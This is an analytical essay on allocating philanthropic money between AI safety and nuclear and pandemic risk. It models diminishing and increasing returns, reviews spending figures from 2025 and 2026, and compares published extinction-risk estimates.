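The best size for an organisation is disputed. The 80,000 Hours essay on small charities suggests that diminishing returns start after hundreds of hires, not a couple. At $200,000 per person per year, $40 million has paid for only 200 person-years, or 20 people for a decade, which is well short of that. *Grow vs stay small for startup nonprofits* (2026) starts from the opposite view, that small non-profits have more impact per dollar by default and accept diminishing returns when they grow. It compares them with investors. Berkshire Hathaway holds $382 billion in cash because it can't find good enough returns for that much money, while a person with modest savings can.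 The paper still favours growth, since a large organisation can do more good in total at a lower rate per dollar. That is a sound reason for a charity to expand, but it doesn't help a donor judge which field will do more with the next dollar.

Many studies have measured publicly funded health research. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 60 papers, 51 of which dealt with scale. Of these, 42 either reached one overall conclusion or left the matter unclear.

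| Unit studied | Increasing returns | Diminishing | Constant | Rising, then falling | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual researcher | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Research team | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Department | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| University or institute | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 8 |

The other nine papers found increasing returns in some circumstances and diminishing returns in others.

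Fifteen papers found increasing returns and nine found diminishing returns, but the difference comes entirely from studies of universities and institutes. Without those, six papers found increasing returns, six found diminishing returns and seven found constant returns. Where team productivity rose and then fell as teams grew, it peaked at a small team size. One study put the peak at 6 to 12 people, and another put it at about 41 in medical science, 21 in biology and 11 in economics and statistics.

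None of these units is an entire field, and Hernandez-Villafuerte and colleagues excluded studies that combined several distinct organisations, such as research clusters and science parks. They also couldn't compare the quality of the papers, so the count of 15 to 9 gives weak and strong studies equal weight. About half of the 51 papers measured output by publications. The choice of measure can reverse the result, as in one study that found diminishing returns in papers published but increasing returns in citations.

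The figures are still useful to a donor in a small field. If large universities get more from each dollar because their researchers share equipment and support staff, a small field can get much of that benefit without growing, by placing its researchers at a large university.

### Two rising curves in the running example

Suppose the slope rises with the square root of spending in both fields, as in the learning example. AI safety has had 50 times as much money as the other field, so its curve is √50, or about 7.1, times as steep. AI risk is also ten times as large as the other risk, so the next dollar is worth about 71 times as much in AI safety. If the slope rose in direct proportion to spending, it would be worth 500 times as much.

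Neither curve could continue indefinitely. If $2,000 million had removed 5% of AI risk, the square-root version would reach 100% at about $14,700 million, so it would have to flatten before then. A donor who relies on the 71 to 1 figure assumes that AI safety still has increasing returns after 50 times as much spending.

An S-shaped curve drops that assumption. A simple one is

f(S) = S² ÷ (S² + K²),

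where S is total spending and K is the spending that removes half the risk. The curve is steepest when S is about 58% of K, by which point it has removed a quarter of the risk. Its slope is

f′(S) = 2 × S × K² ÷ (S² + K²)².

If K is $1,000 million for AI safety, the field is past the steep part of its curve at $2,000 million, and another $1 million removes 0.0016 percentage points from a 10% risk. If K is $100 million for the other risk, that field is near the steepest part of its curve at $40 million, and another $1 million removes 0.0059 percentage points, about 3.7 times as much as in AI safety. If K is $1,000 million for the other risk as well, that field is still on the flat early part of its curve. Another $1 million then removes only 0.00008 percentage points there, and the same money removes about 20 times as much in AI safety.

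| K for AI safety | K for the other risk | Better use of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000m | $100m | Other risk, by 3.7 to 1 |
| $1,000m | $1,000m | AI safety, by 20 to 1 |
| $10,000m | $100m | Other risk, by 16 to 1 |
| $10,000m | $1,000m | AI safety, by 4.6 to 1 |

Where the next dollar is worth more depends mostly on the small field's K, the amount it would cost to do half the job there. If K for AI safety is $1 billion, the next dollar is worth the same in both fields when the small field's K is about $216 million. Raising K for AI safety to $10 billion raises that break-even point only to about $460 million. A donor therefore learns more by estimating K for the small field than by refining the estimate for AI safety.

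The first two rows also imply that AI safety work has already removed 80% of the risk, which few people in the field would accept. The calculation treats 10% as the risk without any spending. If 10% is instead the risk that remains today, the original risk was 50%, and each dollar has five times as much effect. When both risks are corrected this way, the other risk's lead of 3.7 to 1 becomes a lead of about 1.2 to 1 for AI safety. The comparison on these curves therefore depends heavily on whether published risk estimates already allow for safety work.

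### Choosing between curves that bend upward

When returns diminish, a donor can give each dollar to whichever field has the steeper returns curve and switch when the other becomes steeper. This method fails when returns increase. If money is split between two projects with increasing returns, moving a dollar from the less productive project to the more productive one raises the total value and widens the difference between them, so moving the next dollar gains more. The best plan is to put everything into one project, at least until its returns start to diminish.

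The steeper slope today doesn't show which project that should be. Moorhouse suggests comparing what projects would achieve at full scale. For each one, the donor estimates

- what share of the problem it could solve in a reasonable best case;
- how much money it needs for a good chance of doing so;
- how likely it is to succeed with that much.

The donor multiplies the size of the problem by the share and the probability, then divides by the cost to get an expected average value per dollar. The donor then fully funds the project with the highest average among those the budget can cover, and repeats the process with the remaining money. Moorhouse offers this as a rule of thumb for donors whose budgets are a fair amount larger than the cost of a typical project and whose options don't affect each other much.

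When K is $1,000 million for both fields, the next dollar is worth 20 times as much in AI safety as in the other field. Raising the other field's funding to $1,000 million costs $960 million and removes about 0.50 percentage points of risk. The same sum spent on AI safety removes 0.98 points. AI safety's advantage is only about 2 to 1 for this larger sum because most of the other field's value comes at higher levels of funding.

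With a larger budget, the two rules recommend different gifts. Following the current slope would put $4,200 million into AI safety before giving the other field anything, and would remove 1.75 points. Giving about $1,750 million of that to the other field would remove 2.28. The best split changes suddenly at a budget of about $1,600 million. Below that, AI safety should get all of it, and just above it, the other field should get about $650 million. No budget makes $100 million the right gift to the other field. A slightly different estimate can therefore move hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas on logarithmic curves it would change the gift only slightly.

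With stakes this large, it is worth finding out K before giving. Suppose a donor has $100 million, knows that K for AI safety is $1,000 million, and thinks K for the other risk is equally likely to be $100 million or $1,000 million. The gift would remove 0.15 points of risk if it went to AI safety. In the other field it would remove 0.52 points if K is low and 0.02 if K is high, an average of 0.27, so the donor should choose the other field. If the donor could learn the other field's K first, they would switch to AI safety when it was high, and the average would rise to 0.34 points. The information is worth as much as giving another $43 million to AI safety.

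Funders can use small trial grants to test a field, but a trial on the flat early part of an S-shaped curve will remove almost no risk even if the field is very promising. A funder should therefore judge the trial by whether it made the next project cheaper or easier to staff, and by whether the people running it can now say what a full programme would cost.

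## Choosing the spending figure

In 2026, philanthropic spending on AI safety is about 60 times philanthropic spending on nuclear risk, but total spending on the two is about equal when governments and companies are included. Under the rule that compares the risk ratio with the spending ratio, a donor who thinks AI is ten times as large a risk as nuclear war should give to nuclear work if only philanthropy is counted, and to AI safety if government and company spending is counted too.

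### What philanthropists spend

The newest AI safety figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of donors whose entries total about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
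| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Others | about $30m | about $60m |

Many of these entries are guesses. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers only the grants it made public, and one of the two funds behind it isn't limited to AI. Longview's 2026 figure is twice what Longview moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all causes, and the bulletin estimates that a quarter will go to AI safety. Some money is also counted twice because one funder passed it to another, though the bulletin's compiler doubts that this changes the total much.

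If returns to annual spending are logarithmic, growth from $550 million to $1.8 billion cuts the value of the next dollar to about 31% of what it was. A donor who favoured AI safety by 2 to 1 in 2025 should then favour the other risk by 1.6 to 1 in 2026, even if neither the risks nor the other field's funding has changed. With a steepness of 0.5, the value falls to about 55% of what it was, and the next dollar is worth about the same in both fields.

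Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to figures from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a grants database, listed in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders, was ending its nuclear grants. Its *Nuclear Challenges* records $100 million of grants for 2015 to 2020 and a final $30 million for 2021 to 2023. In early 2024, *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a summary of conversations with senior people in the field, put total philanthropic nuclear funding at perhaps $30 million a year.

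Grants announced since then fit that figure. In January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced awards to 20 organisations. A group of funders led by Carnegie awarded another $5.4 million the same day. That money is part of the $10.2 million over two years reported in Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025).

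Even "nuclear philanthropy" has no settled definition. For 2021, 80,000 Hours gives a range of $57 million to $190 million, two to seven times the database's total. An older survey, GiveWell's *Nuclear security*, also estimated about $30 million a year. That figure covered several large US foundations but left out most of the $17 million to $18 million budget of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that gets most of its money from other sources.

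Foundations spend roughly $1 billion a year on biosecurity, give or take a factor of two or three. That figure dates from 2024 and covers most work on preventing or containing outbreaks, including vaccines, disease surveillance and drug-resistant infections. Only about $40 million of it goes to work aimed mainly at the worst pandemics, such as controls on the sale of synthetic DNA. Coefficient Giving is probably the largest funder of that work. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page showed more than $260 million in over 140 grants by March 2026, which is the total for all years since the fund began.

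The year of the spending figures matters because the ratio of AI safety spending to nuclear spending has risen so fast. In 2019, donors in effective altruism spent about $40 million on AI safety and philanthropists spent $49.8 million on nuclear issues, a ratio of 0.8. The ratio was about 18 by 2025 and about 60 by 2026. Anyone reusing a published comparison should update the spending figures first.

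### Adding governments and companies

Nobody has a good count of what governments spend to prevent nuclear war. One rough estimate is $1 billion to $10 billion a year, with a mean of about $4 billion, or 5% of the $82.9 billion spent on maintaining and modernising nuclear weapons in 2022. Such a broad count probably includes reactor safety and the security of nuclear materials, much of which has little to do with preventing a war. At the other extreme, the US State Department's arms control bureau had a budget of $31.2 million in 2013.

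Governments may spend up to $100 billion a year on biosecurity, though the true figure could easily be half that. The United States spent about $24 billion in 2023. Including spending by companies and universities raises the upper estimate to about $130 billion.

The figure for AI safety should also include spending by companies and governments. In 2023, four AI companies spent an estimated $32 million on their safety teams. That estimate is based on twice the staff's salaries, so it probably leaves out much of the cost of computing. If a company with a $10 billion computing budget gave 5% of it to safety research, the share that Gan's models treat as usual, it would spend $500 million on computing for safety alone. Governments also spend money on running AI safety institutes and on writing and enforcing AI laws. Including philanthropy, $4 billion a year is a reasonable but rough guess for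 the total.

| What is counted, per year | AI safety | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI ÷ nuclear | AI ÷ pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy aimed at catastrophe | $1.8bn | $30m | $40m | 60 | 45 |
| All philanthropy in the field | $1.8bn | $30m | $1bn | 60 | 1.8 |
| Philanthropy, governments and companies | $4bn | $4bn | up to $130bn | 1 | 0.03 |

With a risk ratio of 10 and logarithmic returns, the top row favours nuclear work over AI safety by 6 to 1 and pandemic work by 4.5 to 1. The bottom row favours AI safety by 10 to 1 over nuclear work and by more than 300 to 1 over pandemic work. Comparing philanthropy for AI with all spending on nuclear risk gives a ratio of 0.45, which is meaningless because the two figures count different things.

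A count of philanthropy omits policy spending because it isn't charity. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than all nuclear philanthropy in a year.

Some spending also falls under two risks. The OpenAI Foundation's work on "AI resilience", the source of its $250 million entry in the bulletin, includes biosecurity. Suppose $100 million of that goes to preventing engineered pandemics. Moving it to the pandemic column lowers the AI figure by only 6% but raises the narrow pandemic figure from $40 million to $140 million, so the ratio between them drops from 45 to 12.

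### Do government budgets make philanthropy less valuable?

Nuclear philanthropy fell from $83.7 million to $27.2 million. Assuming logarithmic returns, this tripled the value of the next philanthropic dollar if only philanthropy counts as spending. If $4 billion of government money counts equally, the value rose by 1.4%. People who know the field disagree about which estimate is closer to the truth.

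The argument for the wide count is that diminishing returns apply to everything spent on a problem, whoever pays. If a philanthropic project were an outstanding way to prevent a war, a government with billions to spend on prevention ought to have funded it already. When a project that seems obviously worthwhile remains undone, there may be reasons that a donor doesn't see.

Defenders of the narrow count reply that much of the most valuable philanthropic work is advising, criticising and lobbying governments, which governments are poorly placed to fund. GiveWell saw the largest gaps in advocacy in the United States and in policy work elsewhere. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, suggests funding studies to "complement and interrogate government-led efforts".

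The disagreement is partly about how much philanthropic work a government dollar replaces. If that amount is w, a field's effective spending is its philanthropic spending plus w times its other spending. The figures below use the narrow and wide spending counts for AI and nuclear risk.

| Philanthropic work replaced by $1 of other spending | Effective spending ratio | Better use of the next dollar at a risk ratio of 10 |
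|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60 | Nuclear, by 6 to 1 |
| 1 cent | 26 | Nuclear, by 2.6 to 1 |
| 4 cents | 10 | About level |
| 10 cents | 4.7 | AI safety, by 2.1 to 1 |
| $1 | 1 | AI safety, by 10 to 1 |

If a dollar of government spending is worth even four cents of philanthropic spending, counting it cancels the nuclear field's lead. A donor can therefore reject the narrow count while still believing that government money is far less useful than philanthropy.

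Government spending can replace philanthropic spending, but it also raises the value of philanthropic work that tries to improve how the government spends its budget. Suppose a $1 million study has a 5% chance of persuading a government to move 1% of a $4 billion budget from useless work to useful work. The study redirects $2 million in expectation. If the budget were $400 million, the same study would redirect only $200,000.

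A donor can choose between the wide and narrow counts project by project. Governments already buy equipment for detecting smuggled uranium, so a donor who wants to pay for more of it should use the wide count. For independent analysis of a government's own war plans, the narrow count is closer to the right figure. The same distinction now applies to AI, since governments have begun to spend substantial sums on it.

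The first open call from the Carnegie-led group drew nearly 500 applications, and the group funded 12 of them, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). This is some evidence of unfunded work, but it doesn't show how good the rejected projects were. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* reports that most promising nuclear projects need more money than any single funder can provide. If so, a small donor can't expect the cheap early opportunities that a logarithmic curve implies at $30 million a year, and the field may be closer to the critical-mass case.

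### Whole problems and single interventions

Almost any problem contains a part that nobody pays for. Philanthropists spend roughly $309 million a year on rapid vaccines and $4.4 million on protective equipment. Measured against all of AI safety, the spending ratio is about 6 for vaccines and about 400 for protective equipment. (The split between areas is very rough, because it assumes that each foundation divides its money equally among the areas it lists.)

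The figure of 400 is the ratio of spending on the whole AI safety field to spending on one pandemic intervention, protective equipment. A donor who uses it also has to count only the part of pandemic risk that equipment could remove. If that part is a tenth, a risk ratio of 10 between AI and pandemics becomes 100, and the next dollar is still 4 times as valuable in equipment as in AI safety. If it is a hundredth, the risk ratio becomes 1,000, and the next dollar is 2.5 times as valuable in AI safety as in equipment.

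The donor can divide AI safety in the same way. Of about 1,100 people at AI safety organisations in 2025, only about 11 worked at those classed under AI control, meaning methods for preventing harm from an AI system that may be trying to cause it. Staff at other organisations also do some of this work, so the real number is higher. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* also lists neglected problems within AI risk, including some that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers wanted. The fair comparison is between the best opportunities in each field, because a large field can have neglected areas too.

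Defining the category too narrowly also leaves out related work that helps. An influenza vaccine programme can shorten the response to an engineered virus, but it isn't counted in the $40 million. If 10% of the rest of biosecurity philanthropy is useful against the worst pandemics, effective spending is $136 million and the ratio to AI safety drops from 45 to 13.

### Money and people

The workforce in AI safety has grown more slowly than its funding. The number of people working full-time at AI safety organisations grew 40% a year, from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Of those 1,100, roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work. If that growth continued through 2026, then under logarithmic returns the next worker would be worth about 71% as much as a year earlier, while the next dollar would be worth 31% as much.

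The headcount is also flawed. It omits many academics and Chinese groups who work on safety but don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and it includes 25 people at one Cambridge centre where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

Recorded spending can grow faster than the number of people doing the work, because funders record a grant when they award it. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) mentions a $36 million grant to Redwood Research in November 2025. Redwood had about ten full-time safety staff that year. At $500,000 per person per year, the grant would pay a staff that size for about seven years, but all of it could be counted in one year's total. A donor should ask when the money will pay for work, particularly after a year of unusually large grants.

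Pay differs between fields too. Dividing $550 million by 1,100 people gives $500,000 per AI safety worker, though companies and governments employ some of them. If a nuclear policy analyst costs $200,000, philanthropy's $30 million supports 150 people. AI safety in 2025 then has about 18 times as much money as nuclear work but about 7 times as many people, and the risk ratio of 10 lies between the two. Money is the better measure if high salaries buy scarcer skills or if much of the cost is computing. Headcount is better if salaries are high only because AI companies compete for the same staff, since the higher pay then buys no extra work.

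### Annual, accumulated and expected spending

The choice of period can change the ratio as much as the choice of funders can. A yearly figure suits work that must be repeated each year, such as staffing a crisis hotline or monitoring a treaty. Research lasts longer, so its returns depend on the total done so far.

The main funders had put roughly $0.5 billion into AI safety by about 2024. Adding their 2025 funding and the amount expected for 2026 brings the total to $2.8 billion. This total excludes a $665 million cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, received in 2021, because money in an endowment doesn't fund research until someone spends it.

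Nuclear philanthropy is much older. MacArthur gave $460 million over three decades, then $130 million through its last two programmes, and Carnegie Corporation of New York has awarded more than $160 million over four decades. Those two foundations alone account for about $750 million, without adjusting for inflation. The ratio of AI safety to nuclear spending is therefore below 4 for accumulated spending, compared with 60 for yearly spending. Some of the old nuclear work has lost its value, since a study of Soviet warheads does little to reduce the risk from today's arsenals. But even if only half of the accumulated nuclear spending still counts, the ratio is about 7.5, and AI safety keeps a small lead at a risk ratio of 10.

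For the threshold and logarithmic models, neither figure is quite right, because people have to solve the problem before the danger arrives at time T. What matters is S(T), everything they will have spent by then. An extra dollar today raises S(T) by one dollar, unless it displaces somebody else's. With x and y as the limits of the log-uniform range, the chance that it solves the problem is

1 ÷ [S(T) × ln(y/x)].

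Past spending matters only as part of S(T). Suppose people have spent $2 billion so far and will spend another $18 billion before the danger arrives. The next dollar is then worth a tenth of what the formula gives for $2 billion, because in most of the worlds where $2 billion isn't enough but $20 billion is, others will solve the problem without the donor's help.

On this view, the value of a dollar falls when expectations of future funding rise, which can happen years before the funding arrives. If donors in 2025 already expected the growth behind the apparent threefold fall from 2025 to 2026, that growth was already part of S(T), and its arrival doesn't change the value of a dollar.

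The table shows how much the ratio of AI to nuclear philanthropy depends on the period chosen. The nuclear totals cover only the two foundations, plus $30 million a year from 2027, so the true ratios in the last three rows are lower.

| Period | AI safety | Nuclear war | Spending ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 alone | $0.55bn | $0.03bn | 18 |
| 2026 alone | $1.8bn | $0.03bn | 60 |
| All years to the end of 2026 | $2.8bn | $0.75bn | 3.7 |
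| Expected by the end of 2027 | $4.6bn | $0.78bn | 5.9 |
| Expected by the end of 2035 | $39bn | $1.0bn | 39 |

The 2027 row assumes that AI safety gets another $1.8 billion that year. The last row depends on a large wave of new giving.

Since nobody knows when the danger will arrive, a donor should average the value of the dollar across the possibilities, not the spending. If S(T) is equally likely to be $4.6 billion or $39 billion, the mean is $21.8 billion. But the average value of a dollar is what it would be if spending were certain to be $8.2 billion, because a dollar does much more when little else is spent. Donors who think AI may become dangerous very soon should therefore discount less for future money than they would using a simple forecast.

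Expected effort is harder to judge for a sudden danger. A commenter on Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, an essay on limiting the damage after a first nuclear explosion, pointed out that past spending understates what people would spend if a danger seemed more likely. The commenter's example is extreme global warming, which people would spend more to address if forecasts for 2100 rose. A slow-building nuclear crisis might bring the same response, but a war that starts by accident would leave no time for extra spending, so the estimate for that case can include only past spending and the ordinary yearly budget.

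### How much money may be coming to AI safety

The expected wave of donations comes from the fortunes that AI companies have created. Smith reports that Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimates that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports Ransohoff's estimate that the resulting donations would total at least $37 billion a year across all causes.

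This figure assumes donors pay out 10% of the assets each year. In the Asterisk discussion *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich said that even wealthy people have tended to give 1% or 1.5% a year. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thought 10% was "not a crazy assumption" but stressed how uncertain it was. He still expected historically large increases in giving to AI safety.

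Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so part of this wealth now has a market price. Canelakes puts the company's charitable fund, the employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts at about $144 billion, down $12 billion in four days because the share price fell. The founders have also pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the pledges aren't legally binding. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. None of these totals is specific to AI safety. Anthropic's giving so far includes $200 million for research on AI and jobs and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

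Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, estimates how much of the money would reach AI safety. In the base case, funding available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. If donors paid out 1% of their assets instead of 10%, and AI safety received the same share of their giving, the annual total for all causes would fall from $37 billion to $3.7 billion, and AI safety would get about $0.7 billion. Chuzeville calls the model a set of scenarios and not a forecast. It also uses a strict definition of AI safety, under which the 2025 total is $0.22 billion, less than half the bulletin's figure.

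The field couldn't use $6.84 billion a year right away. Chuzeville estimates that it could spend only $0.92 billion well in 2028, and that about $20 billion would have accumulated unspent by the end of 2032. From 2033 it could spend the full amount each year. Actual spending from 2028 to 2035 would then be about $35 billion, or more if the field also spent the accumulated money. The table's last row is based on the $35 billion figure.

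While AI safety money is unspent for lack of people, another dollar for ordinary research grants only adds to the backlog. But a dollar that trains a research supervisor in 2026 could let the field use several of those unspent dollars in 2029. Expected funding therefore lowers the value of most gifts to AI safety today, but raises the value of gifts that help the field spend later money well.

### Low spending as evidence of low returns

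Neglectedness assumes that a cause with little funding still has its best opportunities. But the other funders may have looked at those opportunities and turned them down. A simple model used in debates among effective altruists makes the problem precise. A cause's returns are logarithmic, and its marginal value is

(P + u) ÷ S,

where P is the importance and tractability that the donor can see, u is the part the donor can't see, and S is what others spend. On average, u is zero.

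If other people choose causes at random, S carries no information about u, and the donor should use the usual shortcut and estimate marginal value as P ÷ S. If the others know something about u and share some of the donor's values, they put less money where u is negative. A small S is then a sign that u is negative, so marginal value rises more slowly than 1 ÷ S as spending falls.

In the extreme case, the other funders know everything, share the donor's values and move money between causes until no further transfer would help. Every cause they fund then has the same marginal value, whether it gets $40 million or $2 billion. The causes they don't fund have lower marginal values, so the next dollar does the least good in the most neglected causes.

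In the running example, P is 10 for AI safety and 1 for the other risk, which gives the other risk its lead of 5 to 1. If well-informed funders had chosen the spending levels, the two fields would have equal marginal values. If the donor is also right about AI safety, the other risk's importance and tractability would then be a fifth of what the donor thought, which means a u of −0.8. A donor who thinks the spending levels are equally likely to be well informed or unrelated to returns should use a u of −0.4, which cuts the lead to 3 to 1.

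Adjusting P for what the donor already knows doesn't remove the problem, because u is by definition what the donor has missed. It is better to look for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their returns. Governments give little weight to foreigners and future generations, so they would underfund work on preventing human extinction even if it were very productive. Their neglect is therefore weak evidence against that work, much weaker than neglect by a foundation that cares about extinction.

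In 2024, 18.4% of Coefficient Giving's grant money went to AI risk and 4% to biosecurity. If it had dominated funding in both fields and divided its money so that the next dollar would do equal good in each, then under logarithmic returns that split would mean it rated AI risk about 4.6 times as high as biosecurity on importance and tractability combined. A donor who thinks the next dollar does much more good in pandemic work should be able to explain what Coefficient Giving has overlooked.

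The evidence on nuclear risk is mixed. In the comments on *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a reader asked why the same foundation wasn't doing more in this area. The author guessed that AI safety and the worst pandemics were still more pressing, which is a judgement about returns. But the author also mentioned limited staff time, which makes small grants in a new area unattractive when the same hours could go to much larger grants elsewhere. Limited staff time isn't evidence against nuclear work, and the author thought the area would suit medium-sized donors willing to specialise. MacArthur describes its departure as the end of a time-limited programme, which on its face is also weak evidence about returns.

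The same test applies to large budgets. If AI safety funding had tripled because researchers had found much better projects, that would be a reason to raise u, and marginal value would fall less than threefold. But the bulletin finds few newly persuaded donors. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for a long time. To the extent that they are giving more because their assets have grown, the extra money is not evidence of better opportunities, and a donor should apply the full discount.

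## A worked comparison and what changes its answer

The running example put AI risk at 10% and the other risk at 1%, a ratio of 10. In published estimates, existential risk from AI is about 3 to 50 times the risk from engineered pandemics and about 5 to 170 times the risk from nuclear war. These ratios vary partly because people disagree about the risks and partly because they answered different questions.

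### Current estimates of the three risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These estimates predate today's AI systems. A commenter under *Are we already past the precipice* complains that the low nuclear figure, which reflects Ord's view that people would survive a nuclear war, gave others an excuse to dismiss that risk.

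The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that covered all three risks. It ran from June to October 2022, ending the month before ChatGPT came out. A Lancet commission on global health threats still used the tournament's extinction odds in its October 2026 report, according to Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026). The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 subject experts. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave it 3%.

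Newer surveys cover only AI, or a different outcome. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, with no end date. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median estimate was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%. The models' answers varied much less than the researchers' did, but Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating published polls, so their answers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

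The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI can match the best people at mental and physical work by 2030. Experts attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI under slow progress and about two-thirds under rapid progress.

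Individuals sometimes give much higher numbers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives one author's "weakly-endorsed" estimates for all three risks, including 50% for AI.

| Source | Outcome | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | AI ÷ pandemics | AI ÷ nuclear |
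|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3 | 100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 40 | 5 |
| Subject experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 3 | 5 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Author of the forum essay | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 50% | 1% | 0.3% | 50 | 170 |

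The same superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone, but only half as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. A donor therefore has to decide which outcome to use before choosing a ratio. In the expert row, each group of specialists rated its own subject, so the ratio of 3 between AI and pandemics depends on how pessimistic each profession is as well as on the risks themselves.

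Estimates from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) can't go in the table because they are probabilities for possible precursors of an existential catastrophe. In October 2024 the group gave 2.2% for biological weapons and 2.6% for unintentional biochemical accidents.

AI risk and pandemic risk also overlap. The Lancet commission found that only nuclear war and malicious AI could cause extinction this century, and Dockrill (2026) notes in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the malicious AI category includes using AI to create bioweapons. Suppose AI risk is 3%, a third of that comes from pathogens designed with AI, and other engineered pathogens add 1%. Stockpiles of protective equipment would help against both kinds of pathogen, so a donor should count 2% as the risk that pandemic work addresses. AI safety work still addresses the full 3%, because keeping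 AI models from helping design pathogens would reduce the same danger. The ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk is then 1.5 instead of 3.

### Whether nuclear war could end humanity

The widest disagreement is about nuclear war. Vasco Grilo argues in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* (2024) that the annual risk of extinction from it is about 6 in a trillion, more than a million times lower than Ord's 1 in 1,000 per century implies. One of the two estimates behind this figure multiplies three probabilities:

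- a 1.31% chance each year that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war, from forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus;
- a 4.22% chance that soot from the fires would then leave the world unable to produce enough food, even if people shared it fairly and ate the crops now fed to livestock;
- a 1 in a million chance that such a shortage would end humanity.

The product is 5.5 in 10 billion per year. The other estimate, 6.4 in 100 trillion, comes from deaths in past wars. *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors* explains why it is so low. A power law fitted to past wars gives any new war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. Grilo thinks power laws overstate such extremes because the real distribution usually falls off faster beyond some point. He prefers a more flexible curve that allows for this.

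The weakest step is the assumed 1 in a million chance that the famine kills everyone. Grilo chose it because mammal species typically last about a million years, so it is roughly the risk of extinction in an ordinary year. A year of worldwide famine would surely be more dangerous. Grilo mentions that Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for an even larger amount of soot. Using 1 in 10,000 and ignoring the record of past wars gives an extinction risk of about 0.00055% per century, which is still 180 times lower than Ord's. The famine would need about a 1 in 55 chance of killing everyone for this calculation to match Ord's figure.

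Grilo then combines the two estimates with a geometric mean, which gives a result 1/93 the size of the higher estimate. A donor who finds both estimates equally credible and wants an expected value should use the ordinary average, which is about half the higher estimate.

Critics object that the calculation leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. If a donor is 90% sure of Grilo's figure and 10% sure of Ord's, the expected risk is 0.01% per century, almost all of it from the 10%. Grilo answers that a model's predictions affect how much weight it deserves, and that a high risk of extinction fits badly with the history of war. But that history contains thousands of conventional wars and no nuclear exchange, so it is weak evidence against a high risk.

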